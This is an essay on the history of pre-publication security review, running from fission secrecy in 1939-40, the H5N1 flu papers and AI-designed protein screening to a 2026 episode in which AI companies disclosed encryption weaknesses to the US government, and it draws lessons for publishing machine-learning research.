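Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, started to worry about nuclear secrecy in the 1930s. He had realised that if one neutron could make an atomic nucleus release two more, those could act on other nuclei in a chain reaction that might release enormous energy. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists were unenthusiastic, as Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret*. They thought the chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms Szilard then had in mind. They also suspected that he wanted to make money from a patent he had taken out to control how people used his idea.

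News that neutrons could split uranium nuclei reached New York in January 1939. Whether this process, called fission, could sustain a chain reaction depended on how many neutrons each fission released and how many of those caused another fission. If each fission causes 1.1 more on average, the number per generation grows about 14,000-fold over a hundred generations, but if it causes 0.9, the reaction dies out. This is why Szilard particularly wanted to keep measurements of these neutrons private.

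Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, replied "Nuts!" when Szilard asked him about secrecy. Szilard later recalled that both men wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was also interested in fission. He wrote that perhaps physicists should take steps to prevent publication, and that he would send a cable if his colleagues in New York agreed on any. In *The Intellectual Migration*, he remembered telling Joliot more firmly that nobody should publish if fission turned out to release neutrons. On 4 February Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own fission research without mentioning secrecy. When no cable came, Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski assumed that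 Szilard had dropped the idea. In March they reported in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

Fermi and Szilard had independently found the same thing. They sent their results to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. A few days later, Szilard and Edward Teller pressed Fermi to keep the work secret. Fermi considered publication basic to scientific morality, but he accepted the majority's view and asked the journal to delay publication.

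Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist who knew Halban well, then cabled Paris with a fuller plan. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, which would establish who had made each discovery first. The journals would not print the papers until it was clear that publishing them would do no harm. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, and a rival group in Washington agreed to withhold future papers. Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could keep the important results secret, but he went along with it.

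Joliot's group refused in early April. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy. He and his colleagues found it hard to believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact, especially one that seemed to come from two refugees loosely attached to Columbia. They might have taken a cable from Fermi or Bohr more seriously. They also feared that if rivals published first, they would lose funding for research on nuclear power, which they expected to be developed long before any bomb. And they doubted that manuscripts circulating in four countries could be kept from the Germans.

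An American news service had wrongly described the French discovery as confirming work in Washington that actually concerned a harmless side effect of fission. Joliot's group therefore thought the secret was already out, and replied that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late". In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American history of the bomb project, Smyth explains the refusal slightly differently, attributing it to a letter in the *Physical Review* that its authors had submitted before all the Americans joined the agreement.

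Almost everyone else Szilard's friends approached had agreed to cooperate, but one refusal ended the scheme. The Columbia group saw no point in waiting and published too. On 22 April *Nature* printed the French group's estimate that each fission releases three or four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began to support research on nuclear energy.

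### Gregory Breit's committee

When war began in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. Physicists in the neutral United States mostly kept publishing. Szilard asked the government's new uranium committee to organise secrecy, and suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up publications before they had made their names. The committee did nothing. In April 1940 an admiral at one of its meetings suggested that the scientists censor themselves as they thought necessary.

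That February, Szilard had already sent the *Physical Review* a paper on how a nuclear reactor might work, and the editor, Tate (1940), had agreed to hold it until Szilard released it. Szilard also asked Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, later persuaded him to keep the result private.

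The paper reporting Fermi's figure for carbon may have been the most valuable one anyone withheld. German scientists measured carbon later in 1940, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, which they never got enough of. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure could conceivably have changed the course of the war. Some historians have since argued that German officials knew purer carbon might work but chose heavy water because they expected it to cost less. If so, publication might have made less difference.

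Self-censorship failed when authors did not recognise the danger. In June 1940 the *Physical Review* published a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson reporting that they had detected a new element, neptunium, after bombarding uranium with neutrons. Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, had predicted that the same process would lead to another element, later called plutonium, which could undergo fission. Szilard had persuaded Turner to withhold his paper, but McMillan and Abelson had not seen the connection between their work and fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested when the letter appeared.

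In spring 1940, Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed that the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, set up a committee to control publication. He had discussed secrecy at length with Szilard and another Hungarian physicist, Eugene Wigner. The council created a committee for all subjects of possible military interest under the mathematician Luther Eisenhart, and Breit led its subcommittee on uranium.

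In Smyth's account of the procedure, an editor who was unsure whether to publish a paper sent a copy to Breit, directly or through Eisenhart. Breit usually mailed it to the other members of his subcommittee, who included Pegram and Wigner, and then told the editor what they had decided. The subcommittee cleared papers that seemed harmless and withheld sensitive ones, which it circulated to a limited number of researchers. Breit told editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

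Because editors referred the papers, the committee could review a paper even if its authors saw no danger in it, as McMillan and Abelson had seen none in theirs. Editors had to recognise the danger, but far fewer editors than authors needed to be told about it.

The choice of reviewers was much less systematic. In *Gregory Breit*, Breit told Weart (1975) that he had called his group a subcommittee on isotopes to avoid mentioning uranium. He wrote to physicists he trusted, none of whom had official clearance. He left out Szilard, who had done more than anyone to promote secrecy, because some people were prejudiced against him. Someone senior also suspected that the physicist Hans Bethe was unreliable. Relying on personal trust allowed Breit to start within weeks, but it also meant that people could be excluded because of others' prejudices.

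The wider committee had secured the cooperation of 237 journals within a year, according to the National Academies' *The Academy in World War II*. The total number of papers it held back is uncertain, and the best available figure covers only the *Physical Review*. In March 1946 its editor listed 18 letters and articles on nuclear physics that authors had voluntarily withheld, according to APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024). This figure understates how much research was secret, because most American physicists soon joined official war projects, and Smyth reports that referrals to the committee then fell almost to nothing.

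### Why physicists accepted the review

The war quickly changed physicists' minds. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the leading nuclear laboratory at Berkeley, told Breit that six months earlier he would have opposed such a procedure. When he said this, the German army was defeating France, and Lawrence felt that the United States was in many respects already "on a war basis". Joliot had received a similar request in peacetime, from people with much less standing.

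Physicists also kept much of what they normally gained from publication, since colleagues working on fission could still read the sensitive papers and authors could expect credit later. The reviewers were respected scientists who understood the work. They had no power to punish an author who refused to cooperate, but colleagues might have protested, as they had over McMillan and Abelson's letter.

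Breit's promise of later publication was largely kept. After the war, the editor of the *Physical Review* asked Richard Tolman, who had chaired the bomb project's declassification committee, whether to print the withheld papers. Tolman replied that neither authors nor editors had a legal duty to consult anyone, but that doing so would be prudent. Many of the papers appeared in April 1946, including two from early 1941 on the discovery of plutonium. Two of their authors, McMillan and Glenn Seaborg, shared the 1951 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

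A delay of five years had not deprived them of recognition, but their situation was unusual because nearly all their competitors either worked on the same secret project or had also stopped publishing.

### What the silence revealed

The censorship itself was public. TIME reported that the National Academy of Sciences and the National Research Council had announced "voluntary censorship" of American scientific publications, and that the *Physical Review* was appearing once a month instead of twice because there was so little new research that was not secret.

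In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without a neutron hitting them. When Flerov searched foreign journals in 1942, he found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published on fission for two years, according to the Linda Hall Library. He concluded that these countries must be working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging him to build one.

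It is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*. The Soviet physicist Igor Golovin recalled, in a passage quoted by JF Ptak Science Books, that the lack of an American response to Flerov and Petrzhak's discovery helped convince his colleagues as well that the Americans were working in secret. Soviet spies had been sending home information about the British bomb project since 1941, so the silence probably supported a suspicion that the Soviet government had better ways to confirm.

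Delaying one paper in a busy field is hardly noticeable, but the sudden absence of papers on a whole subject can signal that the work is sensitive. Breit's committee stopped publication on a subject that had already produced almost a hundred articles by the autumn of 1939. Reviewers of AI research could create the same signal if several well-known groups suddenly stopped publishing on one topic. They could weaken it by promptly clearing harmless papers on that topic, so that some work continued to appear.

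### The journal editors' statement of 2003

Biologists faced the question after someone mailed letters containing anthrax in the United States in 2001, killing five people. The next year Eckard Wimmer, a microbiologist in New York, and his colleagues announced that they had built a poliovirus from its published genetic sequence. Some politicians asked why a journal had printed the paper.

In January 2003 a group of editors, scientists and officials met in Washington to discuss how journals should handle dual-use results. *Dual-use results and scientific journals* (Campbell, 2005) lists members from *Nature*, the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (*PNAS*) and several other journals, as well as the US Department of Energy. The group agreed that an editor might occasionally find that a paper's potential harm outweighed its benefit, and that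 the authors should then change the paper or the journal should not publish it. Leading journals printed the group's statement in February, but each could decide how to apply it.

The statement was voluntary, but its signatories felt some pressure. Wimmer, who signed it, told *The New York Times* that scientists had been warned the government might misunderstand their work and impose controls. American cryptographers had agreed to the NSA's scheme under a similar threat.

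Editors rarely found anything to stop. Over two months in early 2003, *PNAS* flagged 20 submissions about diseases or pathogens that could threaten public health, less than 1% of all submissions. Its editorial board reviewed them and decided to publish all 20 unaltered. In 2005 the US health department asked the same journal not to publish a paper on how vulnerable the milk supply was to bioterrorism. The journal postponed the paper and met officials, then published it because its editors judged the information was already easy to find.

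These figures could mean that dangerous manuscripts are rare, or that editors do not recognise them. Editors had no shared list of dangerous findings and usually no access to intelligence about who might misuse a paper. They also saw the work only after the experiments were over, when the researchers' colleagues had often heard about the results. A journal that rejected a paper could not stop its authors from sending it to another journal.

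### The H5N1 influenza papers

The statement's hardest test came in 2011, with two papers on H5N1, a bird flu virus that rarely spreads between people but has killed many of those known to have caught it. Each paper described an altered virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use to study human flu. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted one to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted the other to *Nature*.

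The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded the research, as Collins (2012) noted in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*. The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts, to review both papers. The board could only advise, so the authors and journals remained free to publish.

In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general finding, a warning to health officials that H5N1 could adapt to spread among mammals, but redact details that would let others repeat the work. MDedge reported that the board was particularly concerned about the methods sections. Only selected scientists would receive the full information, according to National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance*.

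On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and other leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in experiments that might make H5N1 spread more easily. They said they wanted to give governments and other organisations time to discuss the risks. The pause eventually lasted a year. It applied to new experiments, not to the two papers, so it reduced both the chance of a laboratory accident and the flow of new results.

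In February the World Health Organization brought together flu researchers and health officials, who favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. Fouchier and Kawaoka presented unpublished data there, then revised their manuscripts to clarify their findings. The US government asked NSABB to review the papers again.

The board met on 29 and 30 March. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that members read the revised papers, questioned the authors, consulted flu and security experts, and received a classified briefing. They voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's once further scientific clarifications had been made.

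The majority concluded that the revised papers would not enable anyone to misuse the research in the near term. As they read the data, the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. New evidence about H5N1 in the wild suggested that knowing the mutations could help health officials recognise dangerous strains and choose vaccines. The majority feared that other countries would stop cooperating on flu if the United States seemed to be hiding useful information from them.

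The six dissenters thought Fouchier's data suggested that his altered viruses were as dangerous as the natural strain. They also thought the paper would directly help someone misuse the work. They doubted its benefits because surveillance systems could not yet detect such a virus quickly enough to stop it from spreading. In their view, focusing on laboratory mutations might even distract health officials from more important ones in nature.

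The board had wanted both papers redacted a few months earlier, so the revisions and the conversations with the researchers evidently influenced its decision. But a third of the voting members still disagreed with the majority after hearing the same evidence, including the classified briefing. One member, Michael Osterholm, later complained that officials had arranged the meeting to produce the result they wanted.

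Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* reported that *Nature*'s editor, Philip Campbell, said the journal intended to publish Kawaoka's paper as soon as possible. The paper appeared on 2 May. Fouchier had to wait longer because the Dutch government was using export-control laws to stop him from sending his revised manuscript to *Science*, according to CIDRAP News' *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* (2012). Unlike NSABB's advice, these laws were binding. He applied for a licence under protest and received it in late April. *Science* published the paper in June, about ten months after he first submitted it.

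### Why redaction proved unworkable

NSABB's first plan depended on giving the missing details to people who needed them, but nobody had a system for doing so. The board still saw a "pressing need" for one in March 2012 and described many of the obstacles as legal.

Export law complicated the plan to share withheld details with health officials. The exemption for published research may not cover details that authors share only with selected foreigners, so the plan could have required licences for the officials it was meant to serve. Freedom-of-information laws might also have let people demand copies of the withheld material from American agencies that had it.

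Vaccine developers, surveillance laboratories and health ministries in every country where the virus was spreading also had good reason to read the details. Many of those countries had agreed in 2011 to share flu samples in return for a fairer share of the benefits. Fouchier's research had started with a virus from Indonesia, whose government could reasonably object if Americans decided which Indonesian scientists could read the results.

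Redaction also came late, because Fouchier had already described his work at a conference in Malta in September 2011, and reviewers and colleagues had seen the manuscripts. A plan drawn up before the experiments began could have settled who would hold the details and which laws applied. NSABB advised identifying such problems early in a project, not when a manuscript is ready for publication.

### American rules since the H5N1 dispute

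The US government introduced a policy based on that principle just as the board held its second meeting. The policy required federal agencies to check the life-science research they funded for certain experiments with particularly dangerous pathogens. A 2014 policy gave universities a similar duty. From 2014 to 2017 the government also paused new funding for some experiments that could make influenza and related threats more dangerous.

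In May 2024 the White House published a broader policy to replace these rules. It covered more pathogens and divided research into two categories: dual-use research of concern, and work that could create or enhance a pathogen with pandemic potential. Researchers would first assess their own projects. If a project seemed to fall into either category, a committee at their institution would review it and help write a plan for reducing the risks, including how to communicate the results. Work in the second category also needed review by the federal department funding it.

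The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which called for a replacement within 120 days. The order also stopped federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in certain countries and required agencies to suspend such funding elsewhere until the new policy was ready. (Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities.) Institutions that broke the rules could lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

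NIH asked grant holders to identify affected projects by the end of June 2025 and suspended some of those projects. The replacement policy missed its deadline that September. Researchers therefore faced severe penalties while officials were still deciding what the rules would cover. This gives researchers a reason to avoid the subject, or to describe a project so that it seems to fall outside the rules.

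These policies are much less voluntary than the journals' statement, since a scientist who wants federal money has to accept the conditions. But they apply before an experiment begins, when it is easiest to change. They would be harder to copy in machine learning, where companies fund much of the most advanced research themselves.

### AI-designed proteins and DNA screening

A more successful review involved AI research directly. Companies that make DNA to order often use software to check whether a customer is asking for a gene from a dangerous organism. In 2023 researchers at Microsoft began to test whether AI tools for designing proteins could produce altered versions of harmful proteins that this software would miss. They worked entirely on computers, without making any of the proteins, and found that the software missed thousands of the designs.

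*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) appeared in *Science* on 2 October 2025, almost two years after the project began. Much of the work in between resembled coordinated disclosure in software security. The Microsoft team privately told DNA manufacturers and the makers of screening software about the weakness, worked with them on improvements and alerted the US government. Several of the specialists they worked with became co-authors, including employees of the manufacturers Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies.

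In *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, Murphy, Wheeler and Horvitz describe the collaboration and explain why it concentrated on DNA manufacturers. A protein design does no harm while it exists only on a computer, and making the protein usually requires DNA that encodes it. This companion account appeared as a preprint in December 2024, after the team had developed improvements to the software. The preprint let the team claim credit for the work and inform other researchers ten months before *Science* published the main paper.

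In a second test, the updated tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, according to GlobalSpec. It is unclear how many of the designs would work as real proteins, so the tests measure how well the software recognises designs, not how much harm it prevents. The improvements also protect only against orders placed with companies that screen, and when the paper appeared, no American federal law required all suppliers to do so.

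The authors published their main results but withheld the generated protein sequences and some of the code and methods. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit based in Geneva, holds this material under managed access. Experts assess each request, and more sensitive material has stricter conditions. Microsoft funded IBBIS to run the service long term, and *Science* accepted the arrangement as a substitute for full publication.

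Managed access was far easier here than for H5N1. IBBIS already existed and was willing to take responsibility, and the authors planned the arrangement before publication. Fewer people needed the details, mainly those who develop and test screening software. They had helped design the study, so they were unlikely to suspect that security was an excuse to withhold information.

The same close cooperation made the review less independent. Tessa Alexanian, one of the lead authors, worked at IBBIS, and companies that sold screening products helped decide what to disclose about those products' weaknesses. The authors had little reason to conceal a problem they had spent two years trying to fix, but nobody outside the collaboration published an assessment of what they withheld. An independent reviewer could have checked whether the redactions were too broad or too narrow without repeating the whole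 project.

### What carries over to machine learning

Wasil and colleagues advised AI laboratories to learn from biology and nuclear technology, where scientists have more experience handling dangerous information. How useful those lessons are depends on how many gatekeepers there are, whether researchers agree about the danger, how clearly they can identify it, and when preprints appear.

| | Fission research, 1940 | H5N1 papers, 2011–12 | AI-designed proteins, 2023–25 | Machine learning as a whole |
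|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gatekeepers | A few journals handled most papers | Two journals, a funder and two governments | One team and the companies that could fix the problem | One main preprint site, but authors can publish anywhere |
| Sense of danger | Widely shared once France was falling | Disputed | Shared by those involved | Varies greatly |
| Clarity of the hazard | Clear to a few specialists | Disputed by experts who saw the same data | Measurable with existing software | Usually unclear, except in narrow areas |
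| Preprints | Authors posted copies to colleagues | Uncommon in biology | One, after work on a fix | Usually public before any review |

Security review by journals worked best in 1940 because physicists had few other ways to publish. If the *Physical Review* held back a paper, another American journal was likely to consult the same committee. arXiv is a comparable bottleneck for machine learning, but its moderators would have to find the dangerous papers among hundreds a day, and an author could post a rejected paper on a personal website within minutes. There are fewer ways to publish research that requires a frontier laboratory's computers.

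AI researchers do not share the physicists' sense of emergency. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers about their greatest worry about AI, only about one in ten named malicious use. Lawrence's change of mind suggests that opinion could shift within months after a sufficiently alarming event. A reviewer would do better to have a procedure ready by then. Breit needed only a few weeks to start his committee, but Szilard had been asking for secrecy for years, and during those years the fission estimate that helped to start the British and German programmes appeared.

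Review gives the clearest results when a paper's subject is narrow. The protein researchers could run existing software on their designs, count how many it missed, and repeat the test after the software was repaired. A similar test is possible for a paper on bypassing a particular AI safeguard. The H5N1 experts had no such test and had to predict what a skilled reader might do with the results. Reviewers of a paper on a better way to train models would face the same problem. They would probably split, as NSABB did in 2012, even if everyone involved was competent and honest.

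Preprints are the greatest obstacle to copying journal review in machine learning. The protein study shows that authors can use a preprint safely if they wait for a fix and leave out the sensitive details. Preprint sites can also do some checking. At bioRxiv, the main site for biology, staff and volunteer scientists look for papers that might pose a health or biosecurity risk before posting them. ArXiv could ask machine-learning authors a few questions about misuse when they upload a paper and offer to put those who are worried in touch with a reviewer. Moderators would also need to be able to refer papers, because some authors, like McMillan and Abelson in 1940, see no danger in their work.

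## The 2026 review of encryption weaknesses found by AI

In late 2026, AI companies had to decide how to handle new mathematics that might weaken everyday encryption. Anthropic showed some of its results to academic cryptographers and published them two weeks later. Anthropic and OpenAI reported more worrying findings to the US government, and by 9 December nobody had published the details.

Encryption protects bank logins, private calls and the electricity grid, as Paoletto explains in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. Much of it uses public-key methods such as RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which are safe only while certain mathematical problems remain impractical to solve. Nobody has proved that these problems are hard. Cryptographers trust them because skilled people have failed to solve them despite decades of trying, so a person or machine with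 greater mathematical ability could quickly undermine that trust.

A large enough quantum computer could break both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. Nobody has built one, but NIST has been standardising replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography. NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* describes them as algorithms designed to resist quantum computers, and they run on ordinary machines. NIST published its first three standards in August 2024, according to CipherWatch's *NSA's January 2027 PQC Deadline Is Nine Months Away* (2026). Two use lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Switching to the new standards takes years because many browsers, payment systems and industrial machines use the old methods.

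### The lattice results

Anthropic had already published AI-assisted cryptanalysis. In July 2026 it released two results from its Claude Mythos model, both discussed in *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* (Green, 2026). One weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum digital signature scheme, and the other improved an attack on a simplified version of a common cipher. Publication put hardly anyone at risk because nobody relied on HAWK or the simplified cipher. It was also useful because HAWK was fairly far along in the evaluation for a future standard.

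The lattice results concerned standards that organisations had already begun to adopt. On 16 November, Anthropic shared the results with several cryptographers who were, or soon became, members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group. The group became public on 29 November, with 21 members from universities, research institutions and companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The next day, it published its assessment and Anthropic released the results.

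The Cryptography Incident Review Group concluded that Anthropic's new attack did not threaten NIST's standards in practice. The attack would need a large quantum computer and far more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already far from practical. Anthropic had found no better way for ordinary computers to attack any mainstream lattice system, and some of Anthropic's other results strengthened the case for lattice systems with less internal structure. But the group expected researchers to improve the attack soon, and did not know whether the improvements would make real systems easier to break.

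The group advised organisations to keep moving to post-quantum encryption, because a much smaller quantum computer could break the methods they were replacing. It recommended choosing the highest security level each application could support, combining methods that rely on different mathematics, and designing systems so that engineers could quickly replace a failed method. It also wanted NIST to standardise more alternatives.

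Finally, the review asked the frontier laboratories to disclose what attacks they had tried, which systems had withstood them and how much effort they had made. Failed attacks are evidence that a system is secure, but only if people know how hard the attackers tried. Companies that publish only their successes withhold this evidence from defenders.

Anyone with the right training could check the group's reasoning, because the mathematics was public. The group disclosed that it had used AI models to help estimate the cost of the attack. Nothing in its statement suggests that it asked Anthropic to delay or remove anything.

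### How the group's launch fed rumours

Rumours had started before the group appeared. Knodel (2026) recounts in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that *Nature* published an article on 26 November speculating about a potentially devastating breakthrough. Two days later *The Guardian* described rumours of significant findings at frontier laboratories. The cryptocurrency company Coinbase responded that it had seen no specific information pointing to an immediate practical threat.

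Then Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, posted a link to the group's new website, which had a list of well-known cryptographers and a statement marked "Forthcoming". Many people took this as a sign that something terrible had happened. Weis explained that the group was independent of Anthropic and that he had not been hinting at anything. Anthropic did not answer Otto's questions about the group or the rumours.

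Knodel praised the group but found it somewhat ironic that people treated a body meant to calm them as evidence of catastrophe. The group could have prevented some of the alarm by launching on the same day as its statement, or months earlier, when it had nothing to announce. When a reviewer first appears during an emergency, people take its appearance as a sign of danger, much as Georgy Flerov took the silence of American physicists in 1942.

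Knodel blamed hype for much of the panic, but the rumours were partly right. Two days after the group's reassuring statement, the US government announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in encryption already in use. The statement had covered only the lattice results, so anyone who took it to mean that encryption in general was safe would have been mistaken.

### The undisclosed weaknesses

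Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed on 5 December that they had separately found the weaknesses "in recent months" and promptly reported them to the US government. They had since consulted officials closely "on what to disclose and when". This was a pre-publication security review by the government, though the companies have not described how they and the officials decided.

Private conversations had been going on since the summer, according to VandeHei. The laboratories told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

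The public first heard about the findings from officials on 2 December. The NSA urged the owners of national security systems, which include those holding classified information, to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption immediately. These owners already faced a 1 January deadline under the agency's rules (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). In a joint statement with the White House cyber office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the NSA said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

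Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle supported the call the same day. British officials soon confirmed that there was an undisclosed discovery, according to a news report quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026). This suggests that at least one foreign government knew about it.

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI added that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also planned to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. The expense of this change gives outsiders some reason to think the findings are serious.

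None of these statements named the weakened methods, so people guessed which ones they were. In its guidance, the NSA told operators to find and remove several methods, including some that many websites use, as Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds: AI firms disclosed ‘recent discoveries’ on cryptography*. Filippo Valsorda, who had reproduced the finding about the NIST seeds, used the guidance to infer where the weakness might be. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, said the company had been briefed and told people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. By 7 December, *The New York Times* had identified elliptic-curve cryptography as an area of concern.

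Defenders can use a warning only if it identifies what to replace, and attackers can read it too. The secrecy still had some value, because an attacker who knows roughly where a weakness lies must also work out how to exploit it.

Vagueness also caused problems. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply in value after the announcement. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, said that people were reading too much into the warnings. The security expert Christopher Soghoian feared that organisations would panic and replace their encryption without proper testing, causing important systems to fail. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), he also criticised NIST, whose only statement named no algorithms and did not seem to address the undisclosed findings.

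### What is official and what is not

Much of what people believe about the government's role comes from unnamed sources.

| Claim | Basis as of 9 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI companies found weaknesses in encryption now in use | Official statements by the companies and US agencies |
| Anthropic and OpenAI consulted the government about disclosure | Their joint statement |
| Both companies are increasing limits on AI help with new attacks | Their joint statement, and a later announcement by Anthropic |
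| The NSA asked companies to pause research | Unnamed sources |
| Anthropic, Google and OpenAI paused research | Unnamed sources |
| The NSA is considering new rules for the field | Unnamed sources |

*The Information* reported that OpenAI had stopped its AI from working on mathematics that could break encryption. Then, according to Constantin, *The New York Times* traced the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic to a request from the NSA. On 6 December Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people, that Google's cryptography research had effectively stopped in November. One of them said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October. Geo News carried the Reuters story as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026).

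Several news organisations reported similar requests, which makes the reports more credible, although they may have shared some sources. The accounts differ, however. The *Financial Times* reported on 4 December that the NSA wanted further work confined to small teams cooperating with the agency, so some research may have continued. Anthropic was preparing its lattice results for publication during its reported pause, so either it had finished that work earlier or the pause did not cover everything.

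The same two people told Reuters that the NSA was considering stricter rules. The rules might require people in the AI industry to have American security clearances for sensitive cryptography work. Companies might also have to show the agency significant code-breaking results first and limit customers' use of AI to look for weaknesses in encryption algorithms. The NSA had shared these proposals with companies, but Reuters could not determine whether they would become formal requirements, how widely they would apply or who would enforce them.

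On 8 December, the NSA said it was helping AI companies protect their technology and staff from foreign intelligence services, which were "actively targeting" them. It also said it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). But DiMolfetta (2026) pointed out in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* that the agency did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research. The denial and the reports could both be true if officials think that a pause in one sensitive field does not slow technology in general.

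### How voluntary the pauses were

No known law or order required the companies to report their findings or stop their research, so the pauses were legally voluntary if the accounts are accurate. The companies also appear to have approached the government first. They had good reasons to, since they use the same encryption as everyone else and would have faced severe criticism if somebody had exploited a weakness they had hidden.

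The NSA's request may still have been hard to refuse. VandeHei compared the agency's scrutiny of unreleased models to a "secret regulatory regime", and Anthropic was already in court with the Defense Department.

The best evidence that the review was voluntary would be a company that refused and suffered no consequences. VandeHei could not establish whether every laboratory complied, so such a company may exist, but nobody has publicly identified one.

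The joint statement suggests that the companies had some reluctance about a pause. They said they had stressed to officials the need to move "responsibly and quickly", and they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

The companies' researchers and customers had less choice. Reuters' sources said AI researchers and cryptographers were frustrated that work had almost stopped. An employee can argue with a manager or resign, but cannot continue the research on the company's computers. Under the NSA's scheme of the 1980s, individual authors decided whether to submit a paper and whether to follow the advice, whereas in 2026 a few executives apparently decided for everyone who worked for them.

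### The case for a government role

In a 6 December podcast, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue". He thought encryption was a special case because the government had a strong interest in it, and that officials were right to decide how such work proceeds and "who sees what when".

That argument is somewhat persuasive, because weaknesses in common encryption affect hospitals, banks and armies that have no say in what an AI company publishes. According to VandeHei, the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models thoroughly and handle an unexpected encryption crisis. He considered the cooperation smart and proactive.

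VandeHei also reported that intelligence officials feared China might steal the laboratories' work. Fear of theft is a reason to stop research, not merely to withhold papers, because unpublished results can still be stolen. It also explains why officials might have wanted small teams.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, went further on 8 December, arguing in *AI safety can't wait* (2026) that technology was moving faster than people's ability to keep the public safe. He wanted Congress to pass a law in the first half of 2027 that would require government tests of frontier models before release and let officials delay a model they considered too dangerous, as Loupia (2026) reported in *Microsoft veut interdire les IA capables de casser le chiffrement*. He also suggested that only government bodies and national laboratories might be allowed to have certain dangerous capabilities, such as breaking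 encryption. "Without reliable encryption, every aspect of our societies would be put at risk," he said, according to CNA's *Microsoft sounds alarm on AI risks, urges self-improvement limits* (2026).

Smith's proposal concerns models, but it would greatly affect publication. A model that can find weaknesses in encryption could supply material for many dangerous papers, so a reviewer who stopped one would achieve little if anyone could ask the model for another. But restricting the model would also stop research that no reviewer would have objected to.

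### The objections

Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, supports closer coordination between AI laboratories, security agencies and cryptographers. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) describes careful disclosure as essential when defenders need time to respond. But it opposes slowing the research, because cryptographers learn which systems to trust by trying to break them. Goldwasser declared a commercial interest in the subject, since her company, Duality Technologies, sells a type of encryption product that usually relies on lattices.

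Her distinction is useful because a company can keep looking for weaknesses while delaying publication of the ones it finds. A review of papers restricts only what people publish, but the reported pauses stopped people from looking. If a system that millions use has an undiscovered weakness, pausing the search leaves them exposed without knowing it.

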